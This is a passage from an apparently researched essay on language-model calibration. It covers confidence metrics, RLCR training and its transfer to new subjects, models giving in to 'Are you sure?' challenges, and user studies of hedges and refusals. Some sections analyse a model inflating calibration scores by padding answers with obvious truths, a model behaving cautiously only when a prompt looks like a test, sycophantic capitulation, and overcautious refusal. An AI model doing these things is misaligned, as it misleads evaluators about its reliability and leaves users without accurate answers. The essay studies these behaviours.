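| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked for its confidence | 89% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on its least certain step | 54% | 0.26 | 0.79 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro appears much better calibrated than the trained model when measured by expected calibration error (ECE). Wu and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's accuracy, since high confidence is close to calibrated when nearly every step is right. But the accuracy of the leading models' steps hardly changed with their stated confidence, while the trained model's steps became steadily more accurate as its stated confidence rose.

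A model can lower its claim-level expected calibration error (ECE) by padding its answers with obvious truths. Suppose an answer contains four doubtful claims, each stated with 90% confidence, and two are wrong. The ECE is 0.4. If the model adds 16 obvious truths at 100%, the ECE drops to 0.08, although the doubtful claims are no better calibrated. A developer could guard against this by scoring only the claims that matter to the question, but someone has to decide which claims those are.

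A method that estimates confidence well for a whole answer may not do so for each step. The critic network gave the best-calibrated confidence for complete solutions to these problems, but Wu and colleagues found it unsuitable for single steps. Its estimate fell when a solution reached a contradiction, not at the earlier step that contained the mistake. The critic had learned to estimate the chance of eventual success rather than the chance that the current step is true.

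### What number does "probably" stand for?

Researchers have to convert phrases such as "very likely" into probabilities before they can score their calibration. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* takes its values from a review of how people interpret 35 common expressions. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) averages several studies to get 85% for "very likely", 59% for "somewhat likely" and 21% for "not likely".

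An average can hide a lot of disagreement. In one of those studies, the middle half of readers' values for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. People disagree even more about "possible", which some take to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). A value halfway between would misrepresent both groups, so a model that scores well against such a table can still mislead many of its readers.

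Language models can estimate fairly well how decisive an answer sounds to the average reader. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings of how decisive short answers sounded had a correlation of 0.88 with averaged human ratings. However, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes earlier research in which models' interpretation of uncertainty words shifted with their own beliefs about the statement. A model judge with that bias could read "probably" as stronger when it agrees with the claim.

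The next step is to compare the wording with the model's own confidence, but a simple average of how closely they match can mislead. If a model is nearly certain of 90 claims out of 100 and states all 100 plainly, the average is very high even though the wording doesn't vary with confidence. The measure that Yona and colleagues describe gives each level of confidence equal weight, so this model gets about 0.5, the score for wording unrelated to confidence. They report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

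A model might use hedges in its own consistent way, so that its "perhaps" always means 80%. A developer could then translate its hedges into probabilities with a dictionary made for that model. Liu and Cohan tested this idea on 13 models and 11 question sets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). They estimated each model's confidence from the agreement among its sampled replies, then averaged it over the sentences containing each hedge. For GPT-5, these values were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from a different set.

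For most models, hedges ranked in a fairly similar order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and plain sentences. Excluding plain sentences lowered the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B from 0.88 to 0.27, so whether it hedged was more informative than which hedge it used.

Judges that grade whole answers may also react to the hedges themselves. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* reworded 96 image descriptions without changing the underlying claims, replacing phrases such as "there is" with "there appears to be" and adding openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Three judges, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, raised their average scores by 0.17 to 0.20 points, from between 2.1 and 2.4.

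Part of that increase may be justified, because the judges had flagged more than half of the original descriptions as containing hallucinations, and a hedged false claim is less misleading than an unhedged one. But the researchers added hedges without regard to whether a claim was true, and the formal openings may also have raised scores. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found the opposite bias in Llama 70B, which rated hedged answers in simulated job interviews as showing less understanding than confident answers with the same technical content. A developer can test a judge in advance by giving it true and false claims, each with and without a hedge. A suitable judge would score the hedged version higher only when the claim is false.

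### Does the doubt affect what the model does?

If a reward penalises visible signs of guessing, a model can drop the signs and keep guessing. Similarly, a model trained to state lower confidence may otherwise behave exactly as before. One test is to compare the model's stated confidence with its choices.

Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with behavior in models that had no special calibration training. They asked for a confidence figure from 0 to 100, and separately offered a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. The model stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. Answering at 90% confidence would earn 0.7 points on average, but the model passed in 26.8% of the cases where it stated 90 or more. The correlation between stated confidence and the choice to answer was −0.07, so stated confidence barely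 predicted what the model would do.

However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped predict whether each of four models would abstain, even after accounting for question difficulty and the model's token probabilities. The two results are compatible, because stated confidence can help predict a decision even if it is too high or too low. But stated confidence was also worse than token probabilities at identifying right answers, so it is unclear what it measures.

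Stated confidence may measure a model's willingness to commit to an answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a model answered a question and gave its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The stated confidence tracked this choice more closely than it tracked whether the answer was right. Training a model to state lower confidence could therefore make it more reluctant to answer without improving its judgement of which answers are wrong. If so, average confidence and coverage would fall while AUROC stayed the same.

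Asking for a confidence figure can also act as a cue. A model may learn to be careful when the prompt contains the instruction used in training, or when a question looks like part of a test, and answer everything else as it did before training. A developer who measures calibration only with that instruction would miss this. To detect it, the developer needs to ask ordinary questions that don't mention confidence, then score the model's wording and whether it declines to answer or checks its answer.

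## Does the trained habit hold on new subjects and under pressure?

Developers can train a model on only a small sample of the questions people will ask it. A model that learned to state its confidence on trivia will get questions about tax and medicine, some of them from users who argue with its answers. Its developer will probably also train it further for other purposes. To be calibrated by default, the model has to stay calibrated through all of this.

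### New subjects

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and tested it on six other question sets. Its average ECE was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with correctness-only training and 0.40 before training. RLCR didn't reduce accuracy on the new subjects, which averaged 56%, compared with 54% for correctness-only training. RLCR improved two other models similarly, lowering ECE to 0.20 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.17 for Qwen3-8B.

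The average hides large differences between subjects:

| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLCR | ECE, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

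The gap between confidence and accuracy averages about 21 percentage points, and its direction also varies by subject. The RLCR model was very overconfident on SimpleQA, where its average confidence must have been around 46%, and very underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where it must have been around 61%. Its accuracy differed by 79 points between the two sets, but its average confidence differed by only about 15. The correctness-trained model was well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything and this set happened to be easy.

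An equally accurate model that stated 50% confidence in every answer would have had an average ECE of 0.23 on these six sets, almost as good as RLCR's. RLCR did better than this constant 50% on average Brier score (0.21 against 0.25) and AUROC (0.68 against 0.50). So its stated confidence still partly separated right answers from wrong ones, but only weakly reflected how hard an unfamiliar subject was for the model.

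Training on mathematics carried over less well. On five datasets from other subjects, RLCR's average ECE was 0.25 and its Brier score 0.28, compared with 0.49 for both after correctness-only training. Always stating 50% confidence would have scored better than RLCR on both measures, at about 0.20 and 0.25.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, then tested it on SimpleQA, where it answered only 6% of the questions correctly. Its smoothed ECE fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46 after, and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. They call calibration a transferable "meta-skill" and note that Gemini 2.5 Pro had about the same calibration error, at 0.45.

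The AUROC supports that description better than the ECE does. With 6% accuracy, an ECE of 0.46 means that the model's confidence still averaged about 50%. If a system had shown only answers with at least 50% confidence, it would have given users wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions. That is still a big improvement on the untrained model, which would have given wrong answers to about 80% or more. The critic network, which gave the best-calibrated estimates on mathematics, had an ECE of 0.67 on SimpleQA.

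Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA with Rewarding Doubt, which scores only the confidence figure. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE stayed at about 0.29. The training also helped on a new type of task, questions with several right answers, where ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.18, compared with about 0.1 for a model trained on such questions.

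These transfer tests used only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may transfer the skill better, since their knowledge is broader and deeper, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

### Why some of it carries over

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR might generalise. First, writing out possible errors may help on any subject. Second, the model's answers improve during training, so its confidence has to keep adjusting, which may stop it from learning rules that fit only one stage of its ability. Third, a single network produces both the answer and the confidence, so it can use the same internal information for both.

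Their other experiments partly separate these explanations. Without the written analysis, RLCR's average ECE on the six new sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to the correctness-trained model lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39. The analysis therefore helps, but accounts for a minor part of the difference between the two models.

Using a single network doesn't seem to be enough either. The model that learned to judge its answers only after correctness training had an AUROC of 0.57 on new subjects, about the same as a separate classifier (0.58) and well below RLCR (0.68). A probe of the answering model's internal activity reached only 0.53. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' probe also generalized poorly. It was as well calibrated as their trained model on TriviaQA, but its ECE on MedQA was 0.21, almost twice the trained model's.

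The most likely explanation is therefore that the model was learning to answer and to judge answers at the same time, unless the starting model's outputs were too uniform to learn from.

The 500 written examples that improved RLCR's AUROC on mathematics made it less accurate on other subjects. The version tuned on them had an accuracy of 44% on those subjects, compared with 51% for ordinary RLCR, though its ECE was better, at 0.18 compared with 0.25.

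Damani and colleagues read the model's replies and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field, as if every question were a mathematics problem. Adding a short warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 50%, so the model had lost little of its knowledge. But the warning also raised ECE to 0.21 and lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62. Some of the apparent gain in calibration may therefore have come from the model giving low confidence to these unrelated numbers.

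### When nobody asks for a confidence figure

All of these transfer results come from prompts that request a confidence figure. None of the three groups reports what happens when the model receives only the question.

Research on verbal hedging often has the same limitation. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), for example, elicits hedged answers with a prompt to convey any uncertainty by "precisely hedging".

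The habit will probably weaken when nobody asks for a confidence estimate, because RLCR scores the number in the confidence field and the correctness of the answer, but doesn't reward cautious wording in the answer itself. In one of Damani and colleagues' examples, the RLCR model was asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018 and answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek". It noted in its analysis that this wasn't a well-known name in the field, and it stated 25% confidence. The winner was Annick Bricaud. Someone who saw only the answer field would get a wrong name with no hint of doubt, just as they would from the correctness-trained model, which named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence.

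A direct test would take little work, because Damani and colleagues have released their models. Researchers could ask the RLCR and correctness-trained models the same questions without requesting a confidence figure, then compare how often each one hedges or declines when it is wrong and when it is right. If the two behaved alike, RLCR would have taught the model to express its uncertainty only when asked for a confidence figure.

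### "Are you sure?"

A user who objects to an answer may have spotted a real mistake, so a calibrated model shouldn't ignore objections. Suppose users challenge 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A challenge then cuts the odds that the answer is right to a quarter of what they were. A model that was 90% confident should drop to 69% and keep its answer, while one that was 60% confident should drop to 27% and look for a better one. If users challenge right and wrong answers equally often, a challenge carries no information and shouldn't change the model's confidence.

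In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then replied to every answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate conversation, with "You are wrong!" The models could recheck their work but got no new evidence.

| | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
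|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 | 6 of 67 | 30 of 133 | 11 of 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 | 10 of 69 | 93 of 131 | 11 of 69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 | 7 of 31 | 14 of 169 | 11 of 31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 | 12 of 127 | 14 of 73 | 18 of 127 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 84 more right answers when the user said "You are wrong!" than when the user asked "Are you sure?", but it corrected only one more wrong answer, which suggests it was giving in rather than revising. GPT-5.2 reacted more strongly to the milder question, abandoning more than half of its right answers, compared with fewer than a quarter after the flat contradiction. If an internal estimate of correctness had governed both reactions, the stronger challenge should have had at least as much effect. Saadat and Nemzer conclude that the two phrases trigger different conversational habits.

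They also conclude that good calibration doesn't prevent a model from giving in when challenged, but their evidence is weak. In a third conversation, they asked each model for its confidence from 1 to 100, then added that number to its score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. This isn't a proper scoring rule, since a model does best by stating 100 whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest total, 13,795. It got 169 answers right and 31 wrong, so it would have scored 13,800 by stating 100 every time. Its score therefore can't show that it was well calibrated. Because the confidence question came in its own conversation, the results also don't show how much a challenge changed a model's confidence.

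Models also differ in how well they hold their answers through longer arguments. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) followed each correct multiple-choice answer with eight challenges in random order. These included simple doubt, insults, an appeal to what most people think and a specific wrong answer. Claude 4.5 changed its answer at least once on 347 of 664 questions, DeepSeek-R1 on 260 of 643, and GPT-OSS-120B on 30 of 621. Many of these changes were temporary. Of the nine reasoning models, all but Claude 4.5 held their answers better than GPT-4o, an older model without the same reasoning training.

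Suggesting a specific wrong answer was one of the two most effective challenges against every model, while claiming to be an expert was usually the least effective. The test starts only from right answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, and the test can't show whether it would also keep wrong answers when challenged.

Li and colleagues also tested whether showing a model its confidence would help it keep right answers when challenged. They calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and it averaged 93.5% with little variation. Models changed 9.3% of the least confident third of right answers and 6.2% of the most confident third, a difference of only about six questions. When the researchers inserted the confidence figures into the conversation, GPT-5.1's accuracy across the challenges was 98.3%, compared with 98.5% without any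 figures and 98.9% with random figures between 50% and 100%. Accuracy had almost no room to improve, and the confidence figures were barely informative. Better-calibrated figures might help more, but neither study compared a model before and after calibration training.

Training can directly target giving in to pressure. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, argue that an ordinary reward model's single score does not distinguish dropping a right answer under social pressure from ignoring evidence in the conversation. Penalising every change of mind would reduce the first failure and worsen the second. Their GRPO reward has separate terms for resisting pressure, following the supplied context, keeping a consistent position, avoiding mere agreement and being factually correct. Training with this reward reduced giving in by up to 17 percentage points on a test where the user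 hints at an answer in advance, a form of pressure absent from the training. None of the five terms scores stated confidence, so the method could teach a model when to change its answer without teaching it how much to lower its confidence.

### Training for something else afterwards

Developers often tune a finished model for a particular subject or product, and this can damage its calibration even when the new examples have nothing to do with confidence. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) asked models for a confidence figure before and after such tuning. In one case, standard tuning worsened the Brier score by 14.7 points, apparently on a scale of 0 to 100. The paper's method, which adjusts the size of each training step based on the model's current error, reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

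The damage can also vary between passes through the training data. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tuned models for ten passes and checked after each one how well their confidence scores identified the answers to reject. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the result fell by as much as 0.29 between consecutive passes. A developer who tests calibration and then trains for one more pass may release a noticeably worse model.

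Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. Despite the title, expected calibration error rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance. The experiment provides little evidence about stated confidence, because it measured the probabilities of multiple-choice options, with no user pushing for an answer. The training may also have been too weak. Before it began, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance limited the effect.

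Later tuning may suppress a model's expressions of doubt more than the internal information behind them. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) tuned a model on HotpotQA. The model then made up answers more often when it should have challenged the question or declined to answer, but its internal activity still distinguished questions it could answer from those it couldn't. About 60 training steps on R-Tuning examples restored much of the model's earlier honesty.

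A developer who has to train for correctness after calibration could therefore finish with a short round of such examples. Unlike reinforcement learning, this could work even if the model had stopped abstaining altogether, as Gao and colleagues' model had. But even a small set can disturb a model's answers on other subjects, as the 500 examples in the RLCR experiment did.

These tuning experiments show that later training can weaken a model's existing calibration or honesty. They don't show whether a habit learned from a calibration reward would last longer, because they didn't start from models trained with RLCR or a similar reward.

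## What do users gain and lose when a model admits doubt?

Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together may like the reply "I'm not sure, but it seems so" less than a plain "yes" and rely on it less, yet make a better decision. Researchers measure satisfaction, reliance and the quality of decisions separately, because each can change without the others. Relying less on an answer, for example, improves a decision only if the answer was wrong.

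### Hedges that send people to check

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could have answered from memory. One group had no AI. The others saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, a random half of the replies opened with an expression of doubt. Everyone could search the web.

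| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answer | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

The first-person hedge lowered agreement with the system and raised accuracy. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. Judging from the averages, people accepted about 67% of the system's wrong answers when it never hedged and about 52% when it sometimes wrote "I'm not sure, but". They accepted nearly all of its right answers in both groups.

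The hedges appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so they didn't indicate which answers to distrust. They seem to have worked by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Their accuracy was about the same on both kinds, perhaps because doubt about some answers made them wary of all.

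The size of the gain depended on how often the system was wrong, which in this case was half the time. People without AI did slightly better than any group that had it, and took less time, so the hedges mostly undid harm caused by the system. If it had been wrong on one question in ten, the same 15-point drop in accepting wrong answers would have prevented errors on only 1.5% of questions.

### What readers infer from an explanation

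Doubt that matches the model's real confidence should help users more than random doubt, because they can tell which answers to check. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about the model's confidence reaches readers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants each saw 40 answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

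The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, readers generally thought the models were more accurate than they were.

Other participants saw rewritten explanations, which varied in length and opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers were more confident when the opening expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but didn't help them spot errors. A long explanation can therefore offset some of the effect of a model's hedging.

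Small differences in phrasing also affect how much people rely on a model's answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% that began "I'm pretty confident it's". A model that uses the last two phrases interchangeably therefore gives readers quite different impressions of how reliable its answers are.

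To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers' estimates of whether the answers were correct became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is what listener-aware training aims for. But on the multiple-choice questions, where people also chose answers themselves, their choices were no more accurate.

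This seems to be because they had nothing better to turn to. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they rejected it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Kim's participants could look things up, so doubting an answer could lead them to a better one.

### More detail can bring less checking

Access to a search engine isn't always enough. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions of the same kind, with links and a search panel beside each reply. The model was again right on half of them. Each group saw either no uncertainty information, a single number for the whole answer, a diagram with a number for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on the words the model was least sure of.

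| Uncertainty display | Agreed with the model | Right answer | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One figure for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A figure for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Highlighting increased agreement with right answers from 83% to 89% and with wrong answers from 52% to 57%. A word's probability partly reflects how predictable it is in its sentence, so a false answer can contain few highlighted words, and the unmarked text may have reassured people.

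The diagram made people check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram in place of outside evidence. That would be reasonable if its figures were reliable, but they were a model's own estimates, which the researchers had deliberately not selected for quality.

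Poor estimates may be one reason this experiment found no gain in accuracy. Another may be that participants were already sceptical. Without any display of uncertainty, they agreed with the model 67% of the time, compared with 81% in Kim's experiment three years earlier, so there was less blind trust to correct. All had experience with language models and nearly all had a degree, so a less experienced group might have benefited more.

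The source of the doubt also affects how people respond. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) had 240 people predict health insurance costs with help from an AI model. People relied on its predictions less when it reported uncertainty, and the drop was larger when the uncertainty came from randomness in the data than when it came from gaps in what the model had learned.

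That difference could mislead people. If two similar patients can have very different bills by chance, nobody can predict either bill precisely, and the model's estimate may still be the best available. A gap in the model's knowledge is a better reason to look elsewhere, because another source might fill it. Lower reliance on the model is therefore a poor measure of success unless the experiment also measures whether people's predictions improved.

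### How people rate doubt and refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of satisfaction in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people 18 general questions with an AI's answers, some right and some invented. In four of the five groups, the AI declined to answer two or four of the questions.

People liked right answers best, then invented ones, then refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated right answers about 0.75 points above invented ones, and answers of either kind almost 2 points above refusals. They preferred invented answers to refusals even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the right ones. Training on ratings like these rewards guessing and adds to reward models' existing bias against hedging.

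Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18, adding "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information" raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

The refusals didn't lower people's opinion of the system as a whole. People in all five groups rated its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness about the same. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which people similarly judged a system that withheld uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as one that always gave a prediction.

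People also judged the remaining answers of systems that sometimes refused to be no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically recognise caution as discernment. But the refusals in this experiment replaced right and invented answers equally, so half of the remaining answers were still wrong, and people were correct to see no improvement. They might see one if a model declined mainly when it would have been wrong.

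A hedged answer is milder than a refusal because the person still gets something to use. The evidence on how people rate hedges is mixed. "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's wish to use Kim's system by about a third of a point, and one participant called the system "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it". "It's not clear, but" had no such effect. In the insurance experiment, reporting uncertainty modestly raised satisfaction and made the system seem more useful, even though people relied on it less. Kim and colleagues also describe earlier work on a music recommender, in which accurate signals of confidence increased trust the most.

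These results suggest that people can accept a model admitting a limit when its reply still helps them. People expect an insurance forecast to be uncertain but want a definite answer to a yes-or-no question. This explanation remains a guess because none of these experiments compared the same hedge across both kinds of task.

Users can also give higher ratings to replies that harm them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which 2,405 people received AI advice while considering personal conflicts. People rated replies that endorsed their behaviour 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that didn't, and were 13% more likely to want to use the system again. These replies also made them more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

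These experiments are evidence about agreement, not confidence. Both approval and criticism of someone's behavior can be firm or tentative, so the experiments can't show whether people prefer a confident tone. They do show that a developer can't assume the reply people like best is the one that serves them best.

### Would people leave a chatbot that often declines?

In a 2025 essay for The Conversation, republished by Live Science as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, University of Sheffield lecturer Wei Xing considers OpenAI's proposal to tell models to answer only above a stated confidence, such as 75%. Xing accepts that this would reduce hallucinations but expects it to ruin the experience of using ChatGPT. According to *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, Xing argues that users could quickly become frustrated and move on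 if ChatGPT admitted ignorance even 30% of the time.

The low ratings for individual refusals support this prediction, but the steady ratings for the whole system count against it. Neither result is conclusive, because Nahar's participants saw refusals on at most 22% of questions, in a session that typically lasted 17 minutes, and were paid to finish it. A customer who can switch to a rival chatbot might be less patient.

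People with a strong need for definite answers would probably leave sooner than others if a model declined to answer. Participants with this need rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did, while those with an average or weak need rated them about the same. Participants with a strong need were also worse at telling right answers from invented ones. If a company stopped its model from declining in order to keep these customers, it would expose them to errors they are less likely to notice.

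The reply to Xing is that errors also drive people away. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game in which people worked with an AI that stated its confidence. Even a few wrong answers with inaccurate confidence figures damaged people's trust and their results, and trust recovered very slowly. Right answers given with too little confidence also did damage, though of a different kind.

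This reply works only when people find out about the errors. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that participants who weren't told the AI's confidence figures were miscalibrated trusted them about equally whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, with average ratings of 4.92 and 4.91. When the researchers told people about the miscalibration, the ratings fell to 4.18 and 4.26.

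Confident errors are most likely to drive users away from a chatbot when they soon discover the mistake, as someone given the wrong train time will at the station. Someone given a false historical date may repeat it for years. Xing's prediction is more plausible in cases like this, because users can see that a chatbot has declined to answer but can't see that an answer is wrong. No published experiment has followed the same people for months as they used both a chatbot that declines when unsure and one that guesses.

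### One hundred questions, two users

How much a user loses when a model refuses to answer depends on what they would have done with the answer. A wrong answer matters more in a court filing than in an argument about films. In 2023, a lawyer filed a brief that cited court opinions ChatGPT had made up.

Suppose both users gain 1 point from a right answer and 0 from a refusal. The film fan loses half a point for a wrong answer, and the lawyer loses 5 points. The table applies these values to the abstaining model that Yona and colleagues simulated, at two levels of discrimination.

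| 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Value to film fan | Value to lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 62.5 | −50 |
| Declines when unsure (AUROC 0.71) | 36 | 5 | 59 | 33.5 | 11 |
| Declines when unsure (AUROC 0.85) | 54 | 5 | 41 | 51.5 | 29 |

With the first cautious model, users lose 39 right answers to avoid 20 errors. That trade is worthwhile only for users who consider an error at least 1.95 times as bad as a right answer is good. The film fan loses nearly half the chatbot's value, while the lawyer goes from a large loss to a small gain. Both benefit when the model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but the film fan would still rather have every answer.

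Yona and colleagues propose a third option, in which the model gives doubtful answers but marks them as doubtful. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge no longer counts as one. They call such an answer "a hypothesis offered for consideration".

In the example, the first cautious model would give its 41 confident answers plainly and the other 59 as guesses, about two-thirds of which would be right. The film fan could accept every answer and get the full 62.5 points. Suppose the lawyer can look up any answer reliably but loses 0.8 points for the effort, so each lookup is worth 0.2. Relying on the plain answers and looking up the guesses would then be worth 22.8 points, slightly more than the 20 from looking up all 100.

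A model that declined those 59 questions would serve the lawyer as well as one that hedged, because the lawyer looks them up either way. A careless lawyer who relied on half of the guesses and looked up the rest would end up with −13.6 points, so declining would serve them much better. This risk is realistic, since Kim's participants still gave the same answer as the AI for 73% of the replies that began "I'm not sure, but". Hedging preserves more useful answers than abstention, but it protects only people who act on the stated doubt.

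### Why hedging everything doesn't help

Now suppose the model adds "I might be wrong" to all 100 answers. The lawyer can no longer tell the 41 reliable ones from the rest. The lawyer gets −50 points by relying on every answer and 20 by looking every answer up, the same as if the model had never hedged. The film fan gets 62.5 points by ignoring the hedges and less by taking them seriously. A calibrated figure wouldn't help either if it were the same for every answer.

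A general warning can still help people who would otherwise trust everything. The random hedges in Kim's experiment apparently worked this way, by making people check more often. But that experiment had only eight questions, and people who see the same warning hundreds of times may stop noticing it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a paper on AI disclaimers, describes this as warning fatigue, in which people start to treat a disclaimer as background text when it appears regardless of topic, confidence or risk.

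Constant hedging would do harm, because people would tire of it and skip even the occasional hedge that mattered. If a chatbot ends every reply about medicines with "check with a pharmacist", that sentence won't stand out when the chatbot has a specific reason to doubt a dose. It would have to name the problem, for example by writing that its two sources give different maximum doses.

### Partial answers and adjustable caution

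A model can often answer part of a question with high confidence. Asked when a minor treaty was signed, it might have high confidence in the decade but not the year. Answering "in the 1850s, though I don't know the exact year" gives the user reliable information without refusing or guessing. For longer requests, the model can complete the parts where its confidence is high and list what it left out.

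PRISMe, a chatbot that explains websites' privacy policies, uses a weaker kind of partial answer. When it can't answer a question, it offers general advice, labeled as such, to avoid frustrating people with a refusal. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) examined 368 of its replies and found that the chatbot also gave broad answers to specific questions when it shouldn't have. If someone asks whether a site sells their location data, advice to review app permissions doesn't answer the question, so a partial answer has to make clear which part of the question it leaves open.

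The film fan and the lawyer could also use the same model with different settings. Under the three-way reward rule, the model should answer above 33% confidence if an error loses half a point, but only above 83% if an error loses 5 points. The chatbot could apply either threshold to the model's stated confidence. Few people would want to choose a percentage, but they could choose between "best guess" and "only if you're sure".

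A setting helps only if it controls a useful signal. In the experiment with highlighted words, people could adjust how uncertain a word had to be before it was highlighted. They still agreed with more of the model's wrong answers than people who saw no highlighting, and some described the colours as "visual noise".

It is also unclear whether the setting should follow people's preferences. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents remember how their users like to interact, assumes that people differ in whether they want to hear about uncertainty. It predicts that people with a strong need for definite answers will choose to hide it. In Nahar's experiment, such people had more trouble telling right answers from invented ones, so hiding the model's uncertainty would remove a warning they particularly need.

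The stakes of a question are a better guide to how much doubt a chatbot should show than the user's personality, since the same person may ask about a legal citation at work and a film in the evening. A chatbot could let people choose how much doubt they see on low-stakes questions and keep a higher confidence threshold for doses, legal citations and large payments. It would sometimes misjudge the stakes, for instance when a question about a film is for a newspaper obituary, so people would still need a way to ask for more caution.

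## What would lead developers to train for it?

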